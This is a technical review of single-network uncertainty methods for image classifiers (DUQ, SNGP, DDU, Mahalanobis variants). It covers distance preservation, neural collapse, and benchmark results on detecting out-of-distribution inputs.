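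In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) extend the bound to a whole network by multiplying over its blocks, which gives L₁ = (1 − α)ᵐ and L₂ = (1 + α)ᵐ for m blocks. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With eight blocks and α = 0.5, distances may shrink to as little as 0.4% of their original size or grow by as much as 26-fold.

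### DUQ and the gradient penalty

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method that van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed, tries to control distances with a gradient penalty instead. It also replaces the softmax layer. Each class c has a centre e_c, which is a running average of the transformed feature vectors of its training images, and a learned matrix W_c that does the transforming. The network's output for class c is

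K_c = exp(−‖W_c h − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

where n is the number of entries in e_c and σ here is a length scale that the developer chooses. K_c is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. DUQ predicts the class with the largest K_c and uses that same value as its certainty. Unlike softmax probabilities, the values needn't add up to 1, so an input can be far from every class.

The gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss:

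λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

The two-sided gradient penalty is smallest when the summed output changes at a rate of 1 as the input changes. A one-sided penalty, which only penalizes rates above 1, would let the network become constant. The two-sided penalty still gives no real lower bound, because it controls the overall rate of change and not the rate in every direction. For example, a function equal to x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so it incurs no penalty even though it does not depend on x₂. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe their explanation of why the penalty helps as speculative.

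In the main DUQ experiment, with CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the OOD data, the penalty raised DUQ's OOD AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax network scored 0.906, so DUQ's distance output beat this baseline only with the penalty. On a simpler pair, with pictures of clothes as the training set and handwritten digits as the OOD data, a very light penalty raised OOD AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955, but the strongest one lowered it to 0.934.

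The penalty also slows training, because training has to differentiate through a gradient. One pass over CIFAR-10 took 103 seconds with the penalty and 27 seconds without it. Spectral normalisation takes less computation but requires residual connections, while a gradient penalty works with any architecture.

DUQ is hard to train on datasets with many classes. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training at first failed to produce a reasonable model on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and attributes this to the gradient penalty. Training succeeded after a switch to spectral normalisation and careful tuning. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) report the same failure on CIFAR-100 but attribute it to the class centres, which become noisy when each class has few images.

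DUQ's single score also mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity. Suppose σ = 0.1 and two class centres have an average squared difference of 0.2 per entry. An ambiguous image halfway between them has an average squared distance of 0.05 to each, which gives K = 0.08. An unfamiliar image at the same distance from its nearest centre gets the same score. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) make this criticism in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, and it is one reason their method, DDU, measures feature density separately from softmax entropy. The mixture may be an advantage for a system that only has to decide whether to reject an input, since both images are risky.

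### SNGP and its Gaussian-process output

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which first appeared in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), combines spectral normalisation with a different output layer. A Gaussian process predicts a value together with a variance, which is small near the training data and grows to a maximum far away. An exact Gaussian process compares each input with every training input, which is too slow for large datasets. SNGP approximates it by passing the feature vector through a fixed set of random cosine functions, φ(h), and learning a linear layer on top:

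logits = φᵀβ

variance v = φᵀΣφ

Here β contains the learned weights, and Σ describes how uncertain those weights are given the training data. SNGP computes Σ once, at the end of training. Each prediction then needs only one pass through the network.

SNGP's final output is a set of class probabilities. The variance affects them by shrinking the logits:

p = softmax(logits / √(1 + (π/8) · v))

The uncertainty therefore passes through the class prediction. Suppose there are two classes, and compare a familiar but ambiguous input with an unfamiliar one that has a clear favourite:

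| Input | Logits | Variance | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 4, 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Unfamiliar, with a clear favourite | 4, 0 | 20 | 0.79 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.62 |

A score based only on distance would rate the last input no more suspect than the first. SNGP rates it the most suspect of the three because its two classes are nearly tied. Postels and colleagues suggest that this link between the score and the class prediction is one reason SNGP ranked errors better than feature-density methods in their tests on altered images.

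Far from all training data, the logits also approach 0, so the probabilities become nearly equal. Liu and colleagues show that equal probabilities are the best prediction in the worst case, when the labels of unfamiliar inputs could be anything. They add that this is too cautious when an unfamiliar input resembles a known class, for example when a classifier trained to recognize trucks is given a pickup truck.

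In a test on two crescent-shaped classes of points, SNGP gave low confidence away from the training data only when it used both spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process output layer. With spectral normalisation and an ordinary output layer, the network was still confident far from the data. With a Gaussian process but no spectral normalisation, it was confident near the OOD points because its features had collapsed.

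### Do these networks really preserve distances?

The guarantee for residual blocks has conditions that practical image classifiers don't meet. In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove that no function with fewer outputs than inputs can be bi-Lipschitz. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and a ResNet-18 feature vector has 512, so around any image there are at least 2,560 independent directions in which changing the pixels has no first-order effect on the features. Taking many small steps, each in such a direction, leads to a very different image with almost the same features. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps moves the image just as far but roughly halves the total change in its features.

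Developers also often set the cap on g's stretch above 1, because this works better in practice. A block may then learn g(x) = (0, −x₂) and erase x₂.

Smith and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee to explain why spectral normalisation still seems to help. When a network reduces an image's resolution, it loses fine detail but can keep broad shapes and shading. They prove that, with a stretch below 1, residual blocks preserve some of the distance between blurred versions of two images. The proof requires the difference between the images to be mostly coarse and to stay so in every layer that reduces the resolution, but they could not prove that it stays coarse.

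Despite these limits, Mukhoti and colleagues cite this analysis to support the claim that spectral normalisation makes a network bi-Lipschitz. *probly* (2026), a software library of uncertainty methods, also describes DDU's features as approximately bi-Lipschitz. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks* (2024) instead builds both bounds into the network's design and uses such a network in DUQ in place of the gradient penalty. However, Smith and colleagues' theorem implies that the network can't keep both bounds if it later reduces the dimension.

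Mukhoti and colleagues have some evidence that the choice of network matters. They trained networks on handwritten digits, including many ambiguous ones, and used pictures of clothes as OOD data. The feature densities of digits and clothes overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, which have no residual connections, but separated well in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. This comparison changes both the architecture and the normalisation, and Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that residual connections alone may account for part of the benefit.

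Postels and colleagues tested the premise more directly by varying the strength of the regularisation. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. To measure how good the uncertainty estimates were, they ranked predictions by certainty and compared the accuracy of the most certain ones with that of predictions taken in random order. If the uncertainty is useful because the network preserves distances, stronger regularisation should improve this measure.

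| Method | Regularisation | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | Spectral normalisation | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalisation | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | Reconstructing the input | 0.76 | 0.96 |

For DUQ, stronger regularisation was associated with clearly worse uncertainty estimates, and for DDU the relation was also negative but weak. SNGP uses the same regularisation as DDU but had a positive correlation, so the effect seems to depend on how a method turns features into uncertainty. The relation was strongest for MIR, which trains the network to keep enough information to reconstruct its input and doesn't control distances.

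The experiment is small and may understate how well spectral normalisation works. Postels and colleagues describe the network as a plain one with three hidden layers of 100 units. If it had no residual connections, nothing guaranteed the lower bound. The measure also concerns errors on rotated digits, and a method could do badly on it and still detect OOD inputs. But they also report that the strength of distance-preserving regularisation didn't correlate strongly with OOD detection performance.

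Their explanation is that these methods preserve the wrong distance. Liu and colleagues' theory requires a distance that reflects meaningful differences between inputs, but spectral normalisation works with the straight-line distance between pixel values, which means little for images. Moving a photograph of a cat a few pixels sideways can change more pixel values than replacing the cat with a small dog on the same background. Even a network that preserved pixel distances perfectly could therefore place the shifted photograph further from the original than the one with the dog.

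### Reading an earlier layer

Jimenez and Katzfuss leave the trained network as it is and look for a layer where the features haven't yet collapsed. For each layer they compute two numbers on familiar data. One is the share of the features' variance that lies within classes:

within-class share = tr(Σ_W) / tr(Σ_T)

tr(Σ_W) is the sum of the features' variances around their class means, and tr(Σ_T) is the sum around the overall mean. The other number is the accuracy of a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class mean. This accuracy tends to be higher in deeper layers, while the within-class share of the variance tends to be lower.

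Their method, probabilistic skip connections, picks the layer with the highest accuracy among those with a within-class share above 0.2. It then compresses that layer's output and fits a probabilistic model, such as a Gaussian process or one Gaussian per class. In the earlier example for the relative Mahalanobis score, the within-class variances add up to 2 and the total variances to 11, so the share is 0.18. The method would reject that layer and try an earlier one.

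The method needs no OOD data or residual connections. Jimenez and Katzfuss report that a VGG16 using it performed as well as a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalisation. However, the within-class share is only a proxy for what a detector needs, because it measures how much variety remains among familiar images of one class. An OOD input could differ from those images in a property that the layer has already discarded.

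### Does neural collapse help or harm detection?

A low within-class share is one sign of neural collapse, the pattern behind MahaVar. Neural collapse develops after the network has stopped making errors on the training set. Each class shrinks towards its mean, the means become evenly spaced, the final layer's weights line up with the means, and the classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

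Neural collapse occurs when a network maps familiar inputs of the same class to tight clusters of features. Feature collapse occurs when it maps unfamiliar inputs into those clusters too. Either can occur without the other. Tight clusters leave more empty space where unfamiliar inputs can be detected, but a network that maps every cat to a single point may also map an unfamiliar animal, such as a mouse, to that point.

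Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a VGG17 network trained on a hundred ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger neural collapse, where each class forms a tighter cluster, were better for detecting OOD inputs (a correlation of 0.77) but less useful for learning new classes (−0.60). The layers also differ in depth, so collapse may not be the cause. Harun and colleagues used energy scores, which are computed from logits, so the result may not hold for distance scores.

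Scaling features to unit length helps separate OOD inputs, but two papers give conflicting explanations based on the same work by Haas and colleagues (2023). Harun and colleagues cite it as showing that unit length induces neural collapse, which improves the separation. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it as showing that features close to neural collapse harm the separation and that unit length partly repairs the damage. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that unit length helps when features are rescaled after training. Mahalanobis++, which uses this rescaling, beat the plain Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 networks, which had strong neural collapse, and in 61% on vision transformers, which had little.

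Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's wider results suggest that the effect of neural collapse depends on the score. Scores based on class means or decision boundaries did better on strongly collapsed networks, while scores based on how well a few main directions reconstruct the feature vector did better on weakly collapsed ones. The ranking of the scores tended to be similar across networks with similar degrees of collapse, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. They note that these are only correlations, and that a causal test would require training networks with controlled amounts of collapse.

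They also point out that neural collapse often appears on the training set but not on the test set. A Mahalanobis detector takes its covariance from the training features, so if those features are much more tightly clustered than the features of new images, ordinary new images will seem far from every class. A threshold chosen on the training images, instead of on a separate calibration set, would then reject too many of these new images.

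## How does deep deterministic uncertainty work?

DUQ and SNGP each combine a regularised network with a special output layer. Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether that output layer is necessary. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), their method, keeps SNGP's spectral normalisation and residual connections but uses an ordinary softmax layer. After training, DDU fits a simple density model to the features. Each input then gets two scores, one for how familiar it is and one for how ambiguous it is.

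### The algorithm step by step

1. Train a residual network with spectral normalisation and the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct class.
2. Run the training set through the network once and keep the feature vector h of each image.
3. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of its feature vectors, and the share π_c of training images that belong to it.
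4. For a new input, compute the density of its feature vector under the weighted sum of these Gaussians.
5. Compute the softmax entropy from the same pass through the network.

The density in step 4 is

q(h) = Σ_c π_c · N(h; μ_c, Σ_c)

where N is the Gaussian density. Mukhoti and colleagues write the same formula as q(z) = Σ_y q(z|y) q(y), with z for the feature vector and y for the class. As a measure of suspicion it becomes s(x) = −log q(h).

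The logarithm of one class's term shows how DDU relates to the Mahalanobis score. With n features, it is

log π_c − ½ d_c(h) − ½ log det Σ_c − (n/2) log 2π

Here d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance, computed with the class's own covariance instead of a shared one. The determinant term lowers the density of classes whose features are widely spread. DDU also sums the density over all classes instead of using only the nearest class, although one class usually contributes most of the sum.

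Two small changes to the network help it keep information about the input. An ordinary ResNet's shortcut connections keep only one of every four positions when they halve the image's resolution, while DDU's average all four. DDU also multiplies negative values inside the network by 0.01 instead of setting them to 0.

Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features and two equally common classes. The first class has mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in both features, and the second has mean (6, 0) and variance 4. A new input has the feature vector (3, 0), so its squared distances are 9/1 = 9 and 9/4 = 2.25:

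N₁ = exp(−9/2) / (2π · 1) = 0.0018

N₂ = exp(−2.25/2) / (2π · 4) = 0.0129

q(h) = 0.5 · 0.0018 + 0.5 · 0.0129 = 0.0073

The log density is −4.9. If the softmax layer's logits are 0 and h₁ − 3, where h₁ is the first feature, both classes get a probability of 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible with two classes.

### Reading density and entropy together

DDU evaluates the density first. If it is low, the input is unfamiliar, and neither the prediction nor its entropy is reliable. If the density is high, the softmax entropy shows whether the input is clear or ambiguous. The order matters because aleatoric uncertainty describes how labels vary among inputs of a given kind, and the training data contain no labels for inputs of an unfamiliar kind.

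The suggested threshold is the density that 99% of the training inputs exceed. In the example, this is a log density of about −8.

| Feature vector | Log density | Softmax entropy | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | −6.0 | 0.01 | Familiar and clear |
| (3, 0) | −4.9 | 0.69 | Familiar but ambiguous |
| (8, 9) | −14.5 | 0.04 | Unfamiliar |

A detector that used only entropy would accept the last input with confidence. If it used only density, it would rank the ambiguous input as the least suspicious of the three. The second problem also occurs outside this example because, as Mukhoti and colleagues note, the densities of clear and ambiguous in-distribution inputs generally overlap.

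Selective prediction requires a single ranking of inputs, which DDU doesn't provide. A system can reject an input if its density is below one threshold or its entropy is above another, but many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, and DDU has no rule for choosing among them. As with the Mahalanobis score, setting the density threshold from the training set can also reject too many new in-distribution inputs.

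### The Dirty-MNIST demonstration

Most standard benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, so they rarely show whether a score distinguishes them from unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST to test this. Half of it is MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and the other half is generated images that each blend two digits. A generative network makes each blend by encoding both digits as lists of numbers, mixing the lists and decoding the result into an image. Each blend has several labels, drawn at random from the probabilities that a group of digit classifiers predicted for it.

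This is the dataset behind the earlier comparison of LeNet, VGG-16 and a ResNet-18, which used pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) as the OOD data. The OOD AUROCs were:

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but images of clothes could have almost any entropy, so many had entropies similar to those of ambiguous digits. Density in the ResNet's feature space separated clothes from digits, but not clear digits from ambiguous ones, and a digit classifier makes most of its mistakes on the ambiguous ones. For example, if a blend is equally likely to be labelled 4 or 9, even the best classifier gets it wrong half the time.

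The theory of distance preservation doesn't fully explain the ResNet's near-perfect AUROC, because the spectral-norm cap chosen by cross-validation was 3, which is too high for the theory's lower bound on distances to hold.

### Why one network's entropy is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data, whose predictions are averaged. The entropy of the averaged prediction has two parts:

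entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The disagreement term, formally called mutual information, measures epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two networks give these probabilities to two classes:

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
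| Unfamiliar | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The ensemble detects the unfamiliar input because its networks disagree, but each network alone gives that input much lower softmax entropy than the ambiguous one. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have about the same entropy in the ensemble's average prediction, and the members clearly disagree more on one of them, at least some members must give that input the lower softmax entropy. A single member's entropy can therefore rank an unfamiliar input as less uncertain than an ambiguous one, even when the ensemble detects the unfamiliar input through disagreement.

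The proof doesn't establish how often this happens. An empirical check used 30 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers from SVHN. The distribution of softmax entropies on those images varied considerably from one network to another.

### Objective mismatch

DDU's Gaussians could also classify inputs. By Bayes' rule, they give the input at (3, 0) a probability of 0.88 for the second class, where the softmax layer gave 0.5. If the features of each class really were Gaussian, 0.88 would be the better estimate. But Mukhoti and colleagues argue that, on real features, one model generally can't be best at estimating both class probabilities and density, a problem they call objective mismatch.

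The argument starts from an identity:

log q(y, h) = log q(y | h) + log q(h)

Training a softmax layer maximises the first term on the right, and a density model should maximise the second. Fitting one Gaussian per class maximises their sum. At that maximum, a small change that improves one term worsens the other by the same amount, so the fit usually maximises neither. One fit can maximise both if the classes are perfectly separated, but not if the data are ambiguous.

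Gaussians have to overlap widely to represent uncertainty between two classes, but then they describe the density poorly. Mukhoti and colleagues illustrated this with three clusters of points in two dimensions, with 4% of the points mislabelled. The table gives the average loss for each task, and lower is better.

| What the fit maximises | Loss on labels | Loss on density |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities only | 0.179 | 5.30 |
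| Both, with one Gaussian per class | 0.217 | 4.76 |
| Density only | – | 4.71 |

Fitting one Gaussian per class estimates density nearly as well as the best density model but is clearly worse at predicting labels. This supports DDU's use of the Gaussians to estimate density and the softmax layer to measure ambiguity.

On CIFAR-10, the mismatch affected the probabilities more than the choice of class. The Gaussians classified 95.9% of test images correctly and the softmax layer 96.0%. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy, was 4.1% for the Gaussians and 2.2% for the softmax layer.

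### The original detection results

In the main experiments, Mukhoti and colleagues trained 25 copies of a Wide-ResNet-28-10, a large residual network, and averaged their OOD AUROCs. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small photographs from 200 classes. "Five networks" refers to the entropy of a deep ensemble's averaged prediction.

| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / Tiny-ImageNet |
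|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| Five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.830 |

DDU did better than the other single-network methods on all five dataset pairs, and about as well as an ensemble of five networks with a fifth of the compute. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.0%, the same as the ordinary network's.

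Some of the gain comes from regularising the network rather than from the density score. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and SVHN as the OOD data, spectral normalisation alone raised the AUROC of softmax entropy from 0.774 to 0.854, and switching to density added only 0.021. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, spectral normalisation left the entropy's AUROC at about 0.94, so density accounts for the whole gain. The gain also depends on the architecture. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data, DDU had an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.938 for softmax entropy.

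Giving each class its own covariance helped when the OOD images resembled the training images. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the AUROC was 0.913 with separate covariances and 0.829 with a shared one. The shared covariance did better when the OOD set was SVHN, which looks very different from both training sets. Its AUROC was 0.984 against 0.979 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.925 against 0.875 for models trained on CIFAR-100.

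The results on ImageNet changed between the preprint by Mukhoti and colleagues and the conference version. The OOD data were ImageNet-O, images from unknown classes that its creators selected because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. This selection puts softmax scores at a disadvantage. For a ResNet-50, the preprint reports an AUROC of 0.594 for DDU and 0.507 for softmax entropy. The conference version reports 0.713 and 0.514, with the same classification accuracy of 74.8%. DDU scores higher in both versions, but the size of its advantage on ImageNet is uncertain.

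Another test used CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and other damage. DDU again detected the damaged images better than the other single-network methods. In this test, every damaged image counts as one to flag, even if the network still classifies it correctly.

### Active learning rewards ignoring ambiguity

Active learning aims to reach high accuracy with few labels by repeatedly selecting unlabelled images for a person to label and retraining the model on the larger set. Labelling an ambiguous image improves the model little, so the score used to select images should be high for unfamiliar images and low for ambiguous ones.

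Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and added five at a time, using an uncertainty score to choose them. Reaching 90% accuracy took 160 labels with DDU's density, 245 with softmax entropy, and 155 with the disagreement of a three-network ensemble. The gap between DDU and softmax entropy grew when the new images came from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy never got above about 50% because it kept choosing ambiguous digits.

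More recent results are less favourable. In the benchmark that accompanies *probly*, choosing images to label by DDU's density gave an average accuracy of 0.814 on CIFAR-10 across labelling rounds, compared with 0.819 for DDU's softmax entropy and 0.794 for an ordinary network with random choice. On a synthetic tabular dataset with five classes, density reached only 0.693, compared with 0.875 for an ordinary network with random choice. That experiment used a plain network with two hidden layers, without the residual connections that DDU relies on. The earlier test, with its pool of mostly ambiguous digits, was an extreme case that suited density well.

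Success at active learning is weak evidence that a method will be good at rejection, because ambiguous images should be among the first that a selective classifier rejects, but an active learner should skip them when choosing what to label.

### The closest test to rejection

The main experiments measure OOD detection and active learning, not accuracy after rejection. The closest experiment to a rejection test uses Pascal VOC, a set of photographs in which the network assigns a class to every pixel. Mukhoti and colleagues applied a range of thresholds to a score and measured how often the predictions that counted as certain at each threshold were accurate. This is close to one minus the selective risk, calculated over pixels instead of images.

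DDU consistently did better than softmax entropy, an ensemble of three networks, and Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off. It took 264 milliseconds per image, compared with 876 for the ensemble and 1,577 for dropout. In one photograph, the network misclassified a large patch. Density was low across the whole patch, while softmax entropy was high only along its edges.

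This is evidence that density can detect errors, but neighbouring pixels share most of their context, so one unfamiliar object can produce thousands of errors at once. Errors on separate photographs aren't grouped this way, and the experiment doesn't test whether density would detect them too.

### Singular covariances and other practical trouble

DDU estimates a separate covariance matrix for each class, which fails when a class has too few images, a problem that a shared covariance avoids. A covariance matrix estimated from m images describes variation in at most m − 1 directions. If there are more features than that, the matrix is singular (it has no inverse) and the Gaussian density is undefined. ImageNet has an average of 1,281 training images per class and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a class of average size has no variation in at least 768 directions.

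The usual fix is to add a small number ε, called jitter, to every feature's variance. AWS Fortuna's *Source code for fortuna.ood_detection.ddu*, which adapts the original DDU code, contains a list of twelve jitter values from 0 to 0.1. In a direction with no variation in the training data, a deviation of δ adds δ² / (2ε) to −log q(h). For δ = 0.01, this is 500,000 when ε is 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.0005 when ε is 0.1. These directions can therefore dominate the score or barely affect it, depending on a setting unrelated to how familiar the input is.

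Singular matrices may also have distorted one of the original checks. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows, so Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST. The average log density of test images rose from −2.7 × 10¹⁴ to −7.9 × 10¹³ and then to −1,279, while softmax entropy showed no clear trend. But the two smaller sets have only about 120 and 240 images per class, fewer than the network's 512 features, which makes their covariance matrices singular. The largest has about 1,200 per class, so much of the jump at 10% probably comes from the covariances ceasing to be singular. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence. The average there rose from −1,290 with 1,000 images per class to −325 with 5,000.

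Log densities of this size also cause a rounding problem. Even 64-bit arithmetic rounds exp(−1,290) to 0, so software that computes q(h) directly gives many inputs the same score. Summing the class densities on the logarithmic scale avoids this.

Storage and computation also grow with the number of classes. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the thousand covariance matrices take 16.8 GB at four bytes per number, and scoring one input takes about 4.2 billion multiplications. The Mahalanobis score needs 25 MB and 6 million multiplications. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the covariance matrices take only about 10 MB.

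### DDU in current software

PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm* implements only the density step of DDU. It fits one Gaussian per class to the features of a trained network and scores inputs by negative log-likelihood. This works with any classifier, but without spectral normalisation and residual connections the features may have collapsed.

*probly* also applies spectral normalisation, and returns the negative log-likelihood as epistemic uncertainty and the softmax entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. Its guide for practitioners recommends deep ensembles for all-round use and DDU as an alternative that needs less compute. The library has no combined score for DDU, so its selective-prediction benchmark ranks inputs by softmax entropy alone. The benchmark therefore tests DDU's regularised network and softmax layer, but not its density estimate.

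## How reliably do these scores detect out-of-distribution inputs?

The best distance scores are good at detecting images that look very different from the training data, but they miss most images from unknown classes that closely resemble known ones. In Kim and Yoon's tests on three ImageNet networks, MahaVar had an average FPR of 16% on the wildlife photographs of iNaturalist and 76% on SSB-Hard, a set of classes similar to ImageNet's own.

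### Near and far OOD data

Researchers call OOD data near if they resemble the training data and far if they don't. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the images of CIFAR-100 are near, because they show other animals and objects in the same style, while close-ups of textures are far. Far data are usually easier to detect, but the ranking of the scores can also change. Kim and Yoon's OOD AUROCs show this for SSB-Hard, which is near, and Textures, a far set of surface patterns:

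| Score | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | Swin-B, near | Swin-B, far | ViT-B, near | ViT-B, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.722 | 0.825 | 0.713 | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.851 |
| KNN | 0.604 | 0.965 | 0.719 | 0.902 | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.473 | 0.897 | 0.746 | 0.884 | 0.714 | 0.893 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.663 | 0.984 | 0.757 | 0.902 | 0.725 | 0.908 |
| MahaVar | 0.687 | 0.984 | 0.773 | 0.902 | 0.731 | 0.908 |

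On the ResNet-50, MSP is the best of the five scores on near data and the worst on far data. This is probably because a near input activates much the same features as a familiar one but favours one class less clearly. The softmax probabilities reflect this ambiguity, but irrelevant features can mask it in a distance score. A far input may instead match one class strongly by chance, as stripes might match a zebra. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores did no better than chance at separating ImageNet photographs from the striped images in Textures.

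The reversal depends on the network, however. On the two transformers, all three Mahalanobis scores beat MSP on both near and far data.

### Which scores lead on which networks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied this dependence more systematically in a benchmark of 22 scores, first posted in 2025 and revised in November 2026. The training sets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. The main comparison covers 280 VGG-13 convolutional networks, trained from scratch in three ways, and 40 vision transformers, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned.

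The benchmark sorts OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. Two measures compare whole datasets, a third compares each image with the average image of its nearest class, and a fourth compares each image with descriptions of the class names. A clustering algorithm then groups the datasets using these four measures. The same dataset can fall into different groups for different training sets. For example, SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is mid for networks trained on CIFAR and far for those trained on TinyImageNet. Kim and Yoon follow an older convention that counts SVHN as far from CIFAR-10.

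The benchmark measures performance by AURC and AUGRC, on test sets that mix OOD images with correctly classified familiar ones. The errors are exactly the OOD images, so the AUROC for detecting errors equals the AUROC for detecting OOD images. For a given network and test set, AUGRC therefore ranks the scores in the same order as OOD AUROC. If half the images are OOD, an AUGRC difference of 0.001 corresponds to an OOD AUROC difference of 0.004.

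Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rank the scores on each test and check every pair for a statistically significant difference, to avoid naming a winner because of a tiny difference. They then look for groups in which no pair differs significantly. For example, if score A ranks first and is significantly better than C, but B doesn't differ significantly from either, the leading group is A and B. The significance tests don't correct for the large number of pairs, but a correction could only add scores to the leading groups.

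| OOD data | Frequent leaders on VGG-13 | Frequent leaders on fine-tuned transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, largest logit | No consistent leader |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

Energy is log Σₖ exp(zₖ), a smooth version of the largest logit. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call both scores margin-based, though neither is the logit margin. The scores that do best on far out-of-distribution data depend more on the geometry of the features. CTM measures the angle between the feature vector and the closest class's weight vector. fDBD averages the feature vector's distances to the boundaries between the predicted class and each other class, then divides by its distance from the mean of all training features. NNGuide multiplies energy by a measure of the feature vector's similarity to its nearest training vectors.

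Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the change on VGG-13 to the length of the feature vectors. Suppose two classes have weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A familiar input with features (4, 0) has a largest logit of 4 and points along the first weight vector, so its cosine similarity is 1. An OOD input with features (5, 12) has a larger logit, 5, but a cosine similarity of only 0.38. The largest logit ranks the OOD input as more familiar, but CTM ranks it correctly. This problem should be rarer near the training distribution, where feature vectors have similar lengths.

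On the transformers, the leading scores for mid and far data mostly measure how badly the main directions of the training features reconstruct a new feature vector. With the columns of U as those directions and μ as the training mean, the simplest version is

s(x) = ‖(I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)‖

If the training features have mean 0 and vary only in the first two of three dimensions, an input with features (1, 1, 2) leaves a remainder of 2. Kernel PCA does the same after a nonlinear transformation, the residual score uses a different origin, and ViM combines the remainder with energy. (pNML instead estimates how far the prediction could change if the last layer were retrained on the input itself.)

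Pretraining may explain the difference. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet's thousand classes has features for many objects that its new task doesn't include. An unknown object can activate those features, which moves its representation outside the directions that the new training data occupy. Pretraining also makes the tests that use TinyImageNet less strict. TinyImageNet comes from ImageNet, so a transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 has already seen the classes that the test treats as unknown.

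Mahalanobis++ was in the leading group in only 2 of the 48 combinations of network type, training set and OOD distance. The 22 scores in the benchmark did not include plain KNN or DDU, so NNGuide is the closest available test of nearest neighbours.

### Current results on ImageNet and pretrained models

Mahalanobis++ does much better on ImageNet. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 21 scores on 47 pretrained ImageNet networks with eight OOD datasets each. Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of the 376 network-dataset pairs, more often than any other score, while the plain Mahalanobis score was best in 6%.

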